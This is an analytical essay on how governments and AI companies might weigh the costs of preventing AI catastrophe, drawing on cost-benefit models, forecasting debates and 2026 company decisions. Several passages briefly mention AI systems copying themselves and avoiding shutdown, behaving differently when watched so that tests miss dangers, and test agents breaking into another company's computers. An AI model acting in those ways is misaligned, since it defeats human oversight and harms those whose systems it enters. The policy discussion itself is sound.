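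In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates of the three dangers to calculate a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

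Shulman and Thornley deliberately use low values in their calculation. With a world population below 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Assuming that the whole benefit arrives in ten years, and discounting it by 7 per cent a year, reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. If they also use less cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

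They do not show that the package would achieve either reduction in risk. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would go to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the AI work would pay for itself by lowering the probability of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

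### Jones's estimates of optimal spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. He observes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In the baseline model of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. He also assumes that no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

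| Assumption changed | Optimal spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other baseline assumptions hold, optimal spending in the model is zero.

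These percentages seem too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones puts GDP per person at about $85,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. On the baseline assumption about effectiveness, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

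Large spending could still be right, but the money would have to work much better than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley's package would remove about thirty times as much risk per dollar, though their figure is also a guess and covers three dangers. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year. At the current official value of a life, ten years of this spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small part of a 1 per cent risk but well over half of a 0.1 per cent risk.

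### What precaution costs

Money spent on safety research is the easiest cost to count. Slowing a technology also delays its benefits, and Shulman and Thornley list better consumer goods and cures for diseases among the things people would miss under very cautious regulation.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk the economic benefits of AI could justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year people use it. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high and the chance of extinction one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists more usually assume, they should stop after two to five years, at a total risk of 2 to 4 per cent. If the danger is 2 per cent a year,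 they should not use it at all on any of these assumptions. Americans value a year of life at about six years of consumption, so a 2 per cent chance of losing everything is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent the AI adds.

Medical progress can raise the acceptable risk because longer lives keep their value better than extra goods do. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the acceptable risk would rise from 4 to 25 per cent or more if AI halved mortality. But in the original model, from *The AI Dilemma*, the economy grows very little without AI. Houlden extends that model and finds that the case for taking large risks is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

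Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case against delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance. Counting only existing people, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he finds that the best plan is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The post presenting the paper stresses that other important considerations would also affect the best date. For example, the analysis leaves out people who are not yet born.

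A rough calculation shows when his argument would rule out a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of soon preventing nearly all deaths, a year's delay would lose as many expected lives as an extra 0.07 percentage points of extinction risk. A delay that removed more risk than this would save lives overall. To do so, a year's delay would have to remove most of the risk if the total is 0.1 per cent, which would be difficult, but less than a hundredth of it if the total is 10 per cent.

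Precaution can also concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies or government laboratories are allowed to build the strongest software, whoever controls them gains an advantage over everyone else. Inspectors who enforce a halt also need wide powers over computing. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so a badly designed safety regime could increase part of the danger it was meant to reduce.

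Restrictions can also backfire when they bind only some developers. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A laboratory may reason that slowing down alone would change nothing, but that if it races, it might at least be safer than the others. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its closest follower overtakes it. This result is largely an assumption, because the model fixes the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12 months. The model still shows why a country with a short lead cannot pause for long on its own.

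States may have self-interested reasons to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* explores how these could lead countries to support a moratorium. Sceptics cite the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed out that shortly after the call for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for artificial superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. One company's plan is weak evidence of what governments would do if they believed the danger was large, but it is a reason not to assume that they will agree.

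### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

All these calculations start from a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use such numbers. They start from the premise that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. The argument is strong against poorly justified restrictions but weaker against public spending, since governments pay for nuclear deterrence without a reliable probability of nuclear war.

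They then argue that no forecaster can adequately explain their forecast to a sceptic. Nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI, so a forecast can't rest on past cases. Nor does anyone have a theory for AI like the one for asteroids, where scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate the effects of a large one. That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

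An official may not need a precise estimate of the risk. If a measure is worth its cost at any risk above one in 5,000, she only has to judge whether the risk is above that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success cannot show whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

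The example shows that an ordinary track record gives almost no evidence of how accurately a forecaster judges rare events, but a researcher could find the exaggeration much faster by asking only about such events. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 500 independent events and none of them happens, her estimates are almost certainly too high, because the chance of that result would be less than 1 per cent if they were right. This test still wouldn't show whether her skill carries over to AI.

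Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages higher guesses. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but leave these out because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. Price puts the burden of proof on the other side. Both positions make sense because they concern different actions, with Price defending serious attention to the danger and Narayanan and Kapoor resisting coercion.

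They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit many estimates of the risk and help even if it is negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and promise to argue for this elsewhere. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions make it worse, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

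Doing nothing also rests on a judgment about the probability. Suppose a measure would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. At the current official value of a life, the benefit to Americans alone would justify the cost if the risk were above about one in 4,800. An official who refuses the measure as too expensive is treating the risk as lower than that, even if she never states a number. If she refuses because she doubts the measure would work, or because it would restrict people's freedom in ways the $100 billion doesn't count, she should say so.

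A risk forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is lower if we would divert it, but that is not a reason to stop preparing to do so. Likewise, a forecaster may estimate a low risk from AI because she expects governments to act. An official deciding whether to adopt a policy should ask for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it.

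### Actions at three levels of risk

The table compares five possible actions. The costs and effects are invented, and each benefit is the value of the American lives saved, at $14.2 million per life. Benefits larger than the cost are in bold.

| Action | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Benefit if it is 1% | Benefit if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and monitoring | $10 billion | 1% | **$48 billion** | **$480 billion** | **$4.8 trillion** |
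| Compulsory testing and outside audits | $100 billion | 3% | **$145 billion** | **$1.4 trillion** | **$14 trillion** |
| Strict limits on the most capable models | $1 trillion | 10% | $480 billion | **$4.8 trillion** | **$48 trillion** |
| Ten-year halt in every major country | $30 trillion | 50% | $2.4 trillion | $24 trillion | **$240 trillion** |
| Ten-year halt in one country while others continue | $30 trillion | None | None | None | None |

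A halt in every major country is worthwhile at 10 per cent and clearly not at 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent it is not worthwhile, but would be if it cost slightly less. A halt in only one country is not worthwhile at any of these probabilities, and would make things worse if a less careful rival took the lead. So someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 1 to 10 per cent has a much stronger reason to seek an agreement between countries, but no stronger reason to support a halt by their own country alone.

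### Deciding without an exact probability

An official who can't choose between the three risk columns could use a rule that needs no probability. The best known is maximin, which selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of continuing is extinction and the worst result of a halt is poverty, maximin favours the halt even if extinction is almost impossible. Anyone who follows it would therefore give in to any Pascal's mugger. A halt could also end in extinction, for instance through a pandemic that better AI would have stopped or a rival who breaks the agreement. Both actions then have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

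It makes more sense to look for measures that are useful under many estimates. In the table, research and testing are worth their cost at all three levels. Some measures also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter test of being worth their cost even if AI posed no danger. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. They expect their measures against pandemics to cost less than that and achieve more. The same measures would help if someone used AI to design a virus, but they would do little against a superintelligent program that controlled weapons or infrastructure, so relying on them alone would leave part of the danger unaddressed.

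Information about a risk can be very valuable when the best action depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent. The strict limits then have an expected benefit of about $1.35 trillion and cost $1 trillion, so she should impose them, for an expected gain of $350 billion. If she could first find out which figure is correct, she would impose them only at 1 per cent, and her expected gain would rise to about $770 billion. Knowing the answer is therefore worth over $400 billion. No study could settle the question completely, but research that gave her a tenth of this benefit would be worth $40 billion.

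Governments can also keep the option to stop AI development without pausing it now. They can record who owns the most powerful computer chips, train inspectors, and pass laws that allow them to order a pause. They can be more cautious about steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy.

But such an option can expire. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that wants to keep the risk below a ceiling and still finish before a rival. A useful pause has to start before the risk passes the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect later development, and end before the developer's lead runs out. In one scenario, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research, while the lead allows only 12. In that case, the ability to stop would be worth little unless the rival stopped too.

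The last approach is to make restrictions depend on what AI systems can do. A government could announce that the strict limits will apply only if tests show, for example, that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model will reach this threshold, and 90 per cent of the danger lies in the cases where one does. The expected cost of the limits then falls from $1 trillion to $200 billion, while the expected benefit at a risk of 0.1 per cent falls only from $480 billion to about $430 billion. The limits become worthwhile even at the lowest risk in the table. People who disagree about the probability can also agree on the rule, because sceptics expect that the limits will probably never take effect.

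Whoever sets the threshold needs a test that detects the ability in time, but the test could miss it in a model that behaves differently when people are watching. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. One method uses a diagram with the possible causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other. The company then adds the controls meant to prevent the accident or limit the damage. For extinction, nearly all the useful controls are preventive, so the threshold has to come well before the ability becomes dangerous. Koessler and Schuett warn that these methods are not sufficient for catastrophic risks. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess the risks before they release a model.

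### Two company decisions in 2026

OpenAI used a capability threshold in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in its tests had broken into another company's computers. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stronger controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

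OpenAI did not need to estimate the probability of extinction before restricting the dangerous ability. It kept selling the rest, which cost much less than abandoning the model. But OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough, and it stood to gain from an early release. Compulsory outside audits would address this conflict of interest, and in the table they are worth their cost even at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

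Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this policy in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the last row of the table, since a halt by one company may achieve nothing if others continue. But if every company follows this policy, none will pause when the race is close, which is when they are most likely to neglect safety.

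In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Admitting evaluators burdens a company only modestly, whatever its competitors do, but slowing down benefits the company and everyone else much less if its competitors don't slow down too.
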